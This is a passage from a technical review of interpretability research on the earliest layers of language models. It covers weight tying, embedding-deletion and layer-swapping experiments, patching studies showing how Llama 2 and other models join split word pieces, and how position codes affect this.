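GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them, which engineers call "tying". Tying produces symmetric scores, which are one reason for an early layer to change the token's vector. McDougall and colleagues give tying as the motive for their definition, though they say only that it "may change" how the model learns some tasks.

More recent work on other models makes the idea more plausible. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied models with similar models that learn two separate matrices. They fitted the best linear map between the matrices, then measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors. For OLMo-1B, an open model with a tied and an untied release, the tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and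 0.525 with the untied input matrix. The matrix of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, had an average similarity of 0.637 with the output matrix of Pythia-2.8B, which is untied, and 0.507 with its input matrix. This suggests that a tied matrix is more like one used to score the next token than one used to represent the current token.

The likely cause is that the output side dominates early training. In the first 1,000 steps of a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient to the shared matrix came from the output. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradient by five, the matrix became more like an input matrix (from 0.216 to 0.222) and less like an output matrix (from 0.384 to 0.369). Both changes are in the expected direction but small, and each setting had only one training run.

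If GPT-2's matrix has the same bias, Layer 0 starts from vectors made mainly for the last step of the computation, and its MLP is well placed to convert them. Lopardo and colleagues, however, conclude that the first layer of a tied model contributes less effectively. With a tuned lens on the input, the tied OLMo-1B was about 9.2 bits from its final prediction and the untied one about 7.0 bits, and the difference between the models narrowed only gradually over the next layers. But that difference is already there before Layer 0 runs. The tuned lens also measures progress towards the final prediction, and a layer that recodes the token so that later layers can read it might make little progress by that measure.

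Models with separate input and output matrices don't have this problem. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in several of them, a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 tie their matrices, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 don't. If tying is the main reason for an effective embedding, the Layer 0 MLP should matter less in the untied models. Repeating the deletion test that McDougall and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small would check this, but nobody seems to have repeated it on an untied or newer model.

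### Deleting the original embedding

The test starts with an ordinary run of GPT-2 small. Just after the Layer 0 MLP has added its output, the experimenter subtracts the token embedding from the residual stream. Later layers then receive

$$h_1 - e_t = p_i + a_i + m_i$$

McDougall and colleagues ran this test on 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and measured the loss on the first 1,024 positions of each. Without the token embedding, the average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did very slightly better. They credit Ryan Greenblatt with first finding this result.

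The improvement is too small to support a conclusion, but it is striking that the loss did not rise over about three million predictions, even though the model never trained without its embedding. The original embedding is therefore redundant after Layer 0. Tying may even explain the small improvement, because in a tied model whatever remains of the embedding at the output raises the score of the current token, and words seldom follow themselves. McDougall and colleagues mention this push towards repetition when they speculate about why heads like the one they studied form, but they don't connect it with the lower loss.

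The test is weaker evidence for the token-only version than it may appear, because $m_i$ is the MLP's output in a normal run, with attention switched on, and $a_i$ also remains in the stream. A Layer 0 that mixed in a lot of context would pass the test as long as its output still identified the token. A more direct test would replace both $a_i$ and $m_i$ with values computed from the current token alone and measure the rise in loss.

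The deletion test doesn't refute the strict version either, because later layers could use a new label for the token just as well as the old one. Some evidence suggests that the stream after Layer 0 offers more than a label. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) took the state of GPT-2 small after the Layer 0 MLP and passed it directly through the weights of head 1 in Layer 9, then through the unembedding. For numerals from 1 to 97, the next number was among the top five results 87.37% of the time, compared with an average of 3.29% across all heads. For "August", the top results included "eighth" and "ninth", so one head's weights can extract a month's place in the year from this state. But Lan and colleagues didn't run the same calculation on the raw embedding, so the information may have been just as accessible before Layer 0.

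### What a later head reads besides the token

McDougall and colleagues also tested how much the head in Layer 10 relies on the effective embedding in practice. They took the 5% of predictions where the head helped most and, for each, the two earlier tokens that received the most attention, leaving out the marker at the start of the text. At each of these tokens they took the state $k$ from which the head computes its key, and kept only the part that points along the effective embedding:

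$$k' = \frac{k \cdot \text{EE}(t)}{\|\text{EE}(t)\|^2}\,\text{EE}(t)$$

The head's attention to the selected tokens had averaged 0.21. It fell by a median of 0.09, and by 0.19 or more in a quarter of cases. If the head read only the effective embedding at a token, its attention would have stayed the same.

They then repeated the experiment with a better stand-in for the token. They ran all the layers below Layer 10, letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker, and used the resulting state in place of $\text{EE}(t)$. This time the median drop was 0.06.

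The first drop, of 0.09, reflects everything at the token's position that the effective embedding misses. Some of that is context that attention has brought in from other tokens. The rest is what the MLPs above Layer 0 have computed from the token alone, and perhaps its position, since the formula for $\text{EE}(t)$ has no position vector. The second run includes this further processing and the position but still excludes other tokens, so the remaining drop of 0.06 comes from context. Context therefore accounts for about two thirds of what the effective embedding misses, though this estimate is rough because medians can't strictly be subtracted from one another. Both drops may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose tokens that already had unusually high attention, which almost any disturbance would tend to lower.

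This shows that the head isn't simply reading from a table of tokens, but it isn't evidence against the token-only version for Layer 0, since attention in ten layers could have brought in context before this head runs. When only a vector from Layer 0 is left, typically more than half of the attention seems to remain, which is a lot for one direction in a stream that ten layers have added to.

### Removing the MLP, and a head that looks back

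Lan and colleagues removed components of GPT-2 small while it continued sequences of months, numerals or number words in prompts such as "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March. Madison born in". They measured how much the model preferred the correct next item to the last item in the prompt. To remove a component, they replaced its output with its average over similar prompts in which the items came in random order. The table shows how much the preference changes when one component is removed from the full model.

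| Component removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 MLP | −62.6% | −96.0% | −84.8% |
| Layer 1 MLP | −9.3% | −34.7% | −8.3% |
| Layer 9 MLP | −71.3% | −84.1% | −84.0% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | −4.6% | −91.9% | −29.9% |

They suggest that the Layer 0 MLP acts as a "further embedding". Replacing the MLP's output with an average is more convincing evidence for this than zeroing it would be, because averaging mostly obscures only which month or number the output represents. The exact token embedding was still in the residual stream, but later layers evidently couldn't use it well. This complements the deletion test, in which later layers did fine with the MLP's output but without the embedding.

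However, we can't tell a component's role from the size of the drop. Removing the Layer 9 MLP does similar damage, and Lan and colleagues believe that this component computes the next item in the sequence, which is not what an embedding does.

The last row of the table is a problem for the token-only version. Earlier research had identified head 1 in Layer 0 as a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to earlier copies of it. Lan and colleagues think it is probably responding to the repeated wording of the prompts. Detecting a repetition requires attending to an earlier token, so the output of GPT-2 small's Layer 0 as a whole depends on more than the current token. The head doesn't fit the local version well either, because the previous "born" in these prompts is five tokens back and finding it doesn't help to rebuild a word or a name. The head's effect varies greatly between tasks,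 and removing it matters little on numerals, perhaps because other heads can take over. Because GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP, the head's output is also part of the Layer 0 MLP's input.

### Pythia, where the design settles part of the question

Pythia's parallel design keeps such context out of the Layer 0 MLP:

$$\text{GPT-2:}\quad h_1 = h_0 + \text{Attn}(h_0) + \text{MLP}\big(h_0 + \text{Attn}(h_0)\big)$$

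$$\text{Pythia:}\quad h_1 = h_0 + \text{Attn}(h_0) + \text{MLP}(h_0)$$

$h_0$ also contains no position vector, so $\text{MLP}(h_0)$ has one fixed value for each vocabulary item. Pythia's Layer 0 MLP is therefore a second embedding table by construction. The same would be true of a Pythia with random weights, so this is no evidence that training favours token-only processing. It also applies only to the Layer 0 MLP. The attention term in the same equation can add information from any earlier token, and the MLPs from Layer 1 onwards receive the result.

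*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that the entire first layer is an extension of the embedding and "only a function of the current token". The researchers infer this from what happens when they remove the layer, as the design of a transformer doesn't guarantee it in any of their models.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

The revised version of Lad and colleagues' paper covers 16 models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Four are GPT-2 models, four are Pythia models, and three are Microsoft's Phi models. The newer additions are three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.2. They used a million tokens of text from random sequences in the Pile, a large open corpus. In one experiment they deleted a layer, so the residual stream passed straight from the layer below to the layer above. In the other they swapped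 two neighbouring layers, running Layer $\ell+1$ before Layer $\ell$. They report layer-by-layer results in most detail for GPT-2 and Pythia.

Deleting a layer or swapping two, without any retraining, left 72 to 95% of the models' top-1 predictions unchanged. Middle layers tolerated both operations, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. The 72 to 95% range can't include Layer 0, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. After those changes, the models spread their probability thinly over many tokens instead of predicting one constant token.

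This also happened in Pythia, whose input and output matrices are separate, so tying these matrices can't be the only reason that later layers depend so heavily on Layer 0.

The collapse doesn't establish Lad and colleagues' conclusion that Layer 0 isn't a normal layer and belongs with the embedding. Deleting Layer 0 also gives later layers input unlike what they were trained on, so they would fail in the same way if Layer 0's contribution were mostly context. The model is also sensitive to deletion of the final layers, and no one has called those layers embeddings for that reason.

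Swapping Layers 0 and 1 keeps every layer in the model, but Layer 1 now runs on the raw embeddings and Layer 0 runs on Layer 1's output. The model's performance collapses, which shows that Layer 0 has to come first. That would be true if Layer 0 acted as an embedding, but also if it collected the previous token for later layers to use.

Lad and colleagues write that without the first layer the network is "blind to the instant context" and thrown off distribution, but this explanation is difficult to interpret. If "instant context" means the neighbouring tokens, then Layer 0 must normally supply information about them, so it can't be a function of the current token alone. If it means the current token, the explanation is consistent but doesn't show why the embedding that remains in the stream isn't enough. The effective embedding provides an answer for GPT-2 small, since later layers there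 seem to have learned to read the MLP's version of the token. Testing whether this holds more widely would require deleting attention and the MLP in Layer 0 separately, whereas Lad and colleagues removed the whole layer each time.

### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues used the pattern of damage to propose that language models work in four stages. In the first, detokenization, early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names. In the second, feature engineering, the model builds up information about meaning. Their evidence for the second stage comes from a linear probe that classifies whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. The probe's accuracy rises through the early layers and peaks around the middle, while the logit lens still shows no confident prediction.

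Prediction ensembling begins at about the middle of the network, where many components jointly turn these features into a guess at the next token. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens start to appear there and are most common at about 85% of the depth. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the next-token distribution narrows. As a check, the researchers ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the network made the final predictions more confident.

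They caution that the stage boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average. The evidence for the two late stages is more direct than that for Layer 0's role, which is inferred largely from the collapse.

Their account combines two versions of the claim, that layer 0 is token-only and that the layers just after it are local. Part of the evidence for locality is that early heads mostly attend to nearby tokens. Another part is a head in Pythia 2.8B that seems to help assemble words. In words that the tokenizer split into four pieces, such as "refurbishments", this head attended from the last piece most strongly to the first. It showed no such pattern on random tokens that didn't form a word.

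## Joining word pieces in Llama 2 7B

Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023, often receives a word in pieces that mean little on their own. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give the example of "northeastern", which the model's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The token embedding of "astern" contains no information about the other three pieces, so some layer has to combine them before the model can treat them as one word. This is detokenization, which Lad and colleagues assign to the first of their four stages.

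A layer that joins word pieces must encode more than individual tokens, though it may well combine only nearby ones. The claim therefore depends on how early the joining starts and whether early attention does much else. The first studies looked for neurons that respond to whole words, or for layers where a probe can detect those words. In June 2026, a patching study traced the process step by step in Llama 2 7B.

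### Neurons that respond to the end of a word

The term comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of how to make neurons easier to interpret. The researchers replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLPs with $x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$, which lets large activations suppress small ones, and trained models with up to 64 layers. In all but the largest model, raters found a quick explanation for about 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. Many early neurons responded to the last piece of a split word. One responded to "ing" after "Trend", for example. But the researchers selected these examples by hand, didn't count such neurons and called their account of the layers very preliminary.

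Some of their other early neurons are harder to reconcile with the local version of the claim. One responded to the token "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of them responded to the English word. The previous word sometimes identifies the language, but Dutch and Afrikaans are so similar that a few neighbouring tokens often wouldn't distinguish them. The study doesn't give the layers of these neurons.

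Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched more systematically in seven Pythia models. They trained probes limited to a few neurons each to detect 21 compound words such as "social security", whose parts mean something different separately. A neuron had to respond to the pair but not to "social" followed by another word or "security" preceded by another word. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a great many unrelated phrases. One in Layer 1 of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

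Adding the activations of three such neurons from one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron. But only one pair can end at each position, so pairs can share neurons as long as each pair has its own combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this for all 21 compound words in Layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. The neurons' responses depend on the previous token, which refutes the token-only version for those layers, but this doesn't show that later layers use the responses.

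### Pieces that fade and words that appear

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to recover nearby tokens from a single hidden state in Llama 2 7B, with a separate probe for each layer and each offset, such as the current token or the one before it. They then tested the probes on the last pieces of 80,606 words from Wikipedia. The probes' accuracy on the current token and the pieces before it fell quickly in the early layers, but there was no such drop for other tokens. The researchers call this drop "token erasure" and also found it in Llama 3 8B.

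The result counts against the strict version of the claim, because if early layers only recorded tokens, the last piece of a word should be as easy to recover as any other token. But the evidence doesn't establish "erasure". Each layer has one probe for all positions, which would miss a piece that the state still encodes in a different direction at the ends of words. The researchers checked whether the probes' training data had too few multi-token names and found that it didn't, but this check doesn't rule out a change in how the piece is encoded.

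They also tried to use erasure to list the token sequences a model processes as words. Their score for a sequence averages how much the probes' confidence in its tokens drops between Layer 1 and Layer 9, and subtracts any drop for tokens outside the sequence. On 500 Wikipedia articles, this gave about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the method found under 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. When they measured the drop to Layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead, it found 0.3% or less. In Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Erasure clearly happens at the ends of words on average, but it does not reliably identify which particular sequences the model processes as words.

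In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the whole word instead. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and split them at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the state at the last piece with every row of the token embedding table. Around layer 15, the closest row was the original word in more than 80% of cases, and for 93.2% of the words it was the closest in at least one layer.

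Words that the tokenizer always splits have no row in the table. For these, Kaplan and colleagues copied the state at the word's last piece into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with states from every layer. The model may have no single representation of each of those words, or their states may not work when inserted at the bottom of the network.

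The two methods test for different properties of the state, so these numbers don't show that always-split words join ten layers earlier than the others. Layer 15 isn't necessarily where the pieces join either, because a state can contain all the information later layers need about a word well before it resembles that word's input embedding. Attention weights suggest that the pieces join much earlier. In 5,571 two-piece words, the second piece attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and then up to 90% less. But attention weights show only where a head reads from, and finding out what information it moves requires an intervention.

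### The same word whole and in two pieces

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, ran that intervention. They too used words that the tokenizer keeps whole, 8,933 of them for Llama 2 7B, and fed each one to the model both as a single token and as an artificial split. In the main experiments the input was a start marker and the word, with no other text. Since the whole word provides a reference, they could measure how well the model had put the pieces together. They call this measure canonicity:

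$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h_{31}^{\text{split}},\; h_{31}^{\text{whole}}\big)$$

Here $h_{31}$ is the residual stream at the word's last position after Layer 30, the second-to-last layer. A value near 1 means the model ended up in nearly the same state as if it had received the word whole. They did not use the output of Layer 31 because the final layer reshapes the stream for next-token prediction.

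The model is more likely to continue a split word as it would the whole word when the split has high canonicity. Its top next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth. For example, the model continues "ad|vanced" much as it would "advanced". After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

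Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that the model handles well with splits that it handles badly. Some pairs share the last piece, like "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). The last position starts from the same embedding in both, so any difference there must come from the first piece through attention. Other pairs share the first piece, like "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention draws on the same first piece in both, so the difference must come from how the model processes the second piece. There were more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. The two splits in each pair differed by at least 0.30 in canonicity, so the results describe strong contrasts rather than the average split.

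In the patching experiment, they copied one activation from the run on "po|or" into the run on "err|or" and let the model finish. They then compared the final state with that of the whole word "poor" and calculated

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

where each $c$ is a similarity to "poor". Averaged over all pairs, the similarity was about 0.43 for the unpatched failed run and 0.95 for the successful one. If a patch closes 53% of the gap, the similarity rises to

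$$0.43 + 0.53 \times (0.95 - 0.43) \approx 0.71$$

That is a large change for one vector in one layer, but the result is still well short of the state for "poor".

### What Layer 1 does

In pairs with the same last piece, patching the last position in Layer 0 had no effect. Patching the output of Layer 1's attention closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component in any layer. The Layer 0 result shows that nothing Layer 0 brings to the last position is enough to change which word the model builds. Busigin and Pinter conclude that before Layer 1 the last position holds only its own token. This goes a little too far, because Layer 0 might bring over something about the first piece that later layers override when they attend to "err" directly.

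Llama 2's design allows Layer 0 to start joining pieces, so the later start is a result of training. For this task, Layer 0 roughly fits the token-only version, but Layer 1 does not.

Because a patch can also change the outcome just by disturbing the run, the researchers patched in the same attention output from an unrelated word as a control. This closed 8% of the gap. After the real patch, the model's top next token matched the one for the intended whole word in 27.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% before the patch and 60.4% for successful splits.

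Three of the layer's heads account for most of the effect. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%. Patching all three closes 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects. The difference between the runs is almost entirely in the value vectors, the content that the heads read at the first piece. Where the heads attend hardly matters, presumably because they attend to the first piece in both runs.

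The output of these heads aligns only weakly with the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the alignment is real. It also depends on the particular first piece, so it isn't a general signal that a word has ended.

When the pairs have the same first piece, the attention output is almost identical in both runs, with a similarity of 0.95, and patching it closes just 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the Layer 1 MLP closes 53%. Busigin and Pinter therefore describe two steps, in which attention brings over a signal about the first piece and the MLP then combines it with the second.

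The evidence for the second step is less clear. The second piece differs in these pairs, so the MLP output from "fo|lder" would carry information about "lder" even if the MLP had not combined the pieces. In pairs where the second piece was the same, the most effective MLP patch was in Layer 2 and closed only 28% of the gap. Some of the 53% may therefore reflect the second piece alone. But the output of the Layer 0 MLP should also carry information about the second piece, and the researchers report that only the Layer 1 patch rebuilt the word to any meaningful extent. The two-step account is probably right, but the steps may be less distinct than the matching figures of 53% suggest.

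Busigin and Pinter also checked whether Layer 1 treats any two neighbouring tokens this way. They repeated the attention patch on a thousand ordinary two-word sequences, paired by second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". No single token exists for "the cat", so they measured similarity to the successful run's late state instead. By this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary sequences and 50.8% for split words.

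This is good evidence for the part of the local version that says early layers use neighbouring tokens mainly to rebuild words. The factor of eight may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the split words for their strong contrasts but didn't select the ordinary sequences that way. Layer 1 attention also has some effect on ordinary sequences, so it does more than join word pieces. The experiment can't test the other half of the local version, that early layers ignore distant text, because each sequence had only two tokens after the start marker.

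### Does the MLP look the word up?

Kaplan and colleagues believe the model has an "inner lexicon", a store of whole words in the MLP weights that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. On this view, attention gathers the pieces of a word and an MLP retrieves the whole word. When they decoded the MLP outputs directly, the whole word appeared a few layers earlier than in the residual stream.

They then took words such as "eating", split them into "eat" and "ing", and removed the MLP outputs that decoded to the whole word. These occurred in about 5% of layers, or one or two out of 32. The share of words they could read from the stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference. This test is partly circular, because they removed the vectors that their method decodes to the word and then used the same method to check for the word.

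A second test avoids this problem. They asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It got 88% right with nothing removed, 74% after they removed random MLP outputs, and 41% after they removed the outputs that decoded to the country's name. The model evidently relies on these last outputs to identify which country the question is about.

Busigin and Pinter disagree that this is retrieval. They multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP at the last piece by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, the normal strength, and then declined, with no threshold or step. They say this rules out a discrete lookup.

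The smooth curve doesn't rule out a lookup, because the researchers scaled the MLP's output after the MLP had computed it. If the MLP had fetched a stored vector for "poor", adding half of that vector would still move the state part of the way, and the curve would still be smooth. A test that could tell the two accounts apart would change the MLP's input gradually, for example by blending the attention signals from "po" and "err", and check whether the output shifts gradually or jumps. The experiment that mixed the names of two countries in Claude used this logic.

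The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and say that a word's representation combines several vectors, possibly from more than one layer. The shared neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia would fit either description. An important difference would be how a model treats combinations it has rarely seen. "Po|or" should be very rare in training, because the tokenizer normally keeps "poor" whole, yet Llama 2 joins it well. A lookup that needs an exact sequence of pieces would not easily explain this.

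Kaplan and colleagues found evidence that Llama 2 stores whole words. A simple classifier on the state of a word's last piece distinguished real words from invented ones made of the same kinds of pieces with 89% accuracy at layer 13, though it was close to chance in the first few layers. On the second-to-last piece, its accuracy was only 61%, so the last piece's state seems to reflect that a word is complete and not just that its pieces often occur together.

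The two studies may also be describing different steps. Busigin and Pinter found that removing any single MLP after Layer 3 barely affected canonicity, but Kaplan and colleagues identified whole words in MLP outputs only from around layers 3 and 4 onward. An early MLP could combine the pieces into a form that later layers can use, and later MLPs could then add vectors that look more like the word's embedding.

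### Longer words

Words in more than two pieces take more layers to join. Busigin and Pinter split words into as many as six pieces and paired words that differed only in the first piece, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". This time they patched the entire residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, to find the earliest layer where the patch closed 80% of the gap. This was Layer 2 for words in two pieces and Layer 5 for words in three. Each further piece added less than one layer, and the earliest layer for six pieces was Layer 6.

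The number of pieces matters, and so does the distance between the differing piece and the end of the word. When three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, the patch reached 80% at Layer 3 instead of Layer 5.

That pattern suggests that some information travels in steps, from the first piece to the second and onwards. To test this, the researchers replaced the states at the middle positions of a successful run with those from the paired failed run. Both runs have the same middle tokens, so any harm must come from information those positions had received from the first piece. Each middle position mattered during a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position along the word.

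Corrupting all the middle positions together reduced canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In the longer words, the combined effect was 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the effects of corrupting each position separately, so when one relay position is corrupted, the others partly compensate.

Most of the canonicity remains even when all the relays fail, but the relays matter more than the percentages suggest, because unrelated words already have a fairly high similarity. If the baselines for five-piece words are like those for two-piece words, a drop of 21% is nearly two fifths of the difference between success and failure. The last piece probably gets the rest by attending directly to the first piece.

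These relays also let a layer depend on text several tokens back without any head attending that far. The state after five layers may therefore not be local, even if the attention in each layer is.

### Twelve models and their position codes

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment on eleven more models and found the same two steps in each, but some models joined the pieces much earlier than others. For words split into two, three and four pieces, the table shows how much of the gap a patch of the full residual stream closed after Layer 1, and the first layer at which it closed 80%. ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, is a relative position code that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

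| Model | Position code | Layers | Closed after Layer 1 (two pieces) | 80%, two pieces | 80%, three pieces | 80%, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 82.8% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE | 24 | 74.0% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 62.2% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 16 | 59.9% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 26 | 51.9% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
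| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 25.8% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 large | learned absolute | 36 | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The paper sums this up as 1 to 5 layers for models with relative position codes and 5 to 10 for those with learned absolute ones. For two-piece words, the six RoPE models all reach 80% by Layer 3. BLOOM and GPT-Neo both reach 80% at Layer 5, where the two ranges meet, but the two models are still far apart after Layer 1. For longer words, BLOOM needs as many layers as the slowest GPT-2 model.

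Size, depth, training data and tokenizer don't separate the models that join word pieces early from those that don't. GPT-J and GPT-Neo both come from EleutherAI and share a training corpus and tokenizer, but after Layer 1 the patch closes 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J and 4.0% in GPT-Neo. They differ in size, but Pythia 410M is smaller than either and behaves like GPT-J. GPT-J also runs attention and the MLP in parallel, but Llama 2 and Gemma 2 join pieces early without doing so.

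Tied input and output matrices are another possible explanation, and Busigin and Pinter don't compare the models on this. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo tie their matrices, while Pythia doesn't. But Gemma 2 also ties them, and it joins word pieces by Layer 2. Position codes are therefore the best candidate, though much of the evidence against tying comes from a single model.

The researchers suggest that with a relative code, a head in Layer 1 can pick out the previous token directly. With learned absolute codes, the model would first have to work out from two position vectors whether one token comes just before the other, which would take several layers. They haven't tested this, and they cite a weight analysis of GPT-2's first attention layer that found structure suited to joining pieces. A clean test would be to train two models that differ only in their position codes.

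The 2.3% for GPT-2 may understate how much has crossed by Layer 1, because later layers can still read "err" at the first position after the patch and push the result back towards "error". A separate experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers patched the first position instead, the patch continued to matter until Layers 5 to 8 in models with learned codes, but only until Layer 1 or 2 in most of the others. GPT-2 may therefore start joining word pieces early but take several layers to finish.

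Much of the evidence for the token-only version came from GPT-2, which, in these results, keeps the pieces of a word partly separate for several layers. RoPE models, which are more like current models, have largely joined two-piece words by Layer 3. Evidence from GPT-2 may therefore make early layers seem more token-only than they are in newer models.

### Predicting failure

If the early layers determine whether the pieces join properly, a probe should be able to tell from an early state whether they will. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest. They averaged the Layer 2 states of each group and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction:

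$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

They report the result as AUROC, the probability that a random successful split scores higher than a random failed one, with 0.5 as chance. In Llama 2 7B the probe reached 0.94 on isolated words, and a new probe fitted to the split words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. The direction from isolated words scored 0.91 on new words in sentences. This suggests that the surrounding text hasn't changed the state much by Layer 2, which fits the local version, though a probe along one direction would miss context that the state holds in other directions.

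The scores slightly overstate how well the probe works, because leaving out the middle 60% of splits removes all the difficult cases. The probe may also be relying on the last piece alone. Several of the paper's failures end in a single letter, such as "advance|d" and "show|n", and a probe could learn that such endings usually mean failure. Shuffling the labels brought the score down to chance, but that wouldn't detect this shortcut. The fair comparison is again with the same probe on the raw embedding of the last piece.

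### Words that are always split, and newer models

The main limit of the patching study is that Busigin and Pinter could test only words that the model normally receives in one piece, because canonicity needs a whole-word token as a reference. Rare words, technical terms and many names are always split, and these are the words that most need joining. Llama 2 received "n|ort|he|astern" in this form many times during training, but "po|or" hardly ever, so it might join the familiar pieces by a more direct route, or even earlier. The results of Feucht and colleagues and of Kaplan and colleagues cover always-split words and also point to early layers, but neither study patched individual components to find which ones join the pieces.

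Gemma 2, the newest of the twelve models, dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a later one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They fed the models questions spelled out one character at a time and checked whether the normal tokens reappeared among the top five readings at any position. At the best layer, between 51.1% and 96.8% of the normal tokens did, depending on the model and the set of questions.

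When Yang and colleagues blocked attention between the characters of the same token in the first five layers, the models recovered fewer words. Removing the recovered words from the residual stream made the models' answers much worse if the removal began in early layers, but hardly affected them if it began in late layers. So these models also seem to rebuild words early and then rely on them.

All three models use RoPE, so position codes alone can't explain how much the depth varied. Gemma 2 recovered most words in its early layers. Llama 3.2 recovered about a quarter there and most of the rest only in its middle and late layers. On character-level input, Llama 3.2's accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7.8 points for Gemma 2. These results show that a relative position code alone doesn't guarantee early joining. They don't contradict the earlier split between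 RoPE and learned codes, because single characters are a much harder test than two word pieces.

There is evidence that still newer models join word pieces, but it doesn't show in which layer. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, split 500 words in two, such as "air|port", in five models that included Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3.6 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They put each split word in a short prompt, computed a vector from the states at later positions, and compared it with the model's own directions for the 500 whole words. The right word came first in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% when they used the directions for the separate pieces. They read the states after the word had ended, not layer by layer at its last piece, so the result would be the same whether the pieces joined in Layer 1 or much later.

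## How position enters: GPT-2, models without position codes, and counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the common account, early layers record tokens and their positions. Whether they record positions at all depends on the model's position code, which was also the best explanation for why some models join word pieces much earlier than others.

GPT-2's position vectors and Llama 2's RoPE both affect the attention score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) writes the common position-encoding schemes in one notation, which makes them easy to compare.

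| Position code | Example | Attention score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute (score in Layer 0) | GPT-2, OPT | $(e_i+p_i)^\top W\,(e_j+p_j)$ |
| RoPE (score in every layer) | Llama 2, Pythia | $q_i^\top R^{(j-i)\theta}\, k_j$ |
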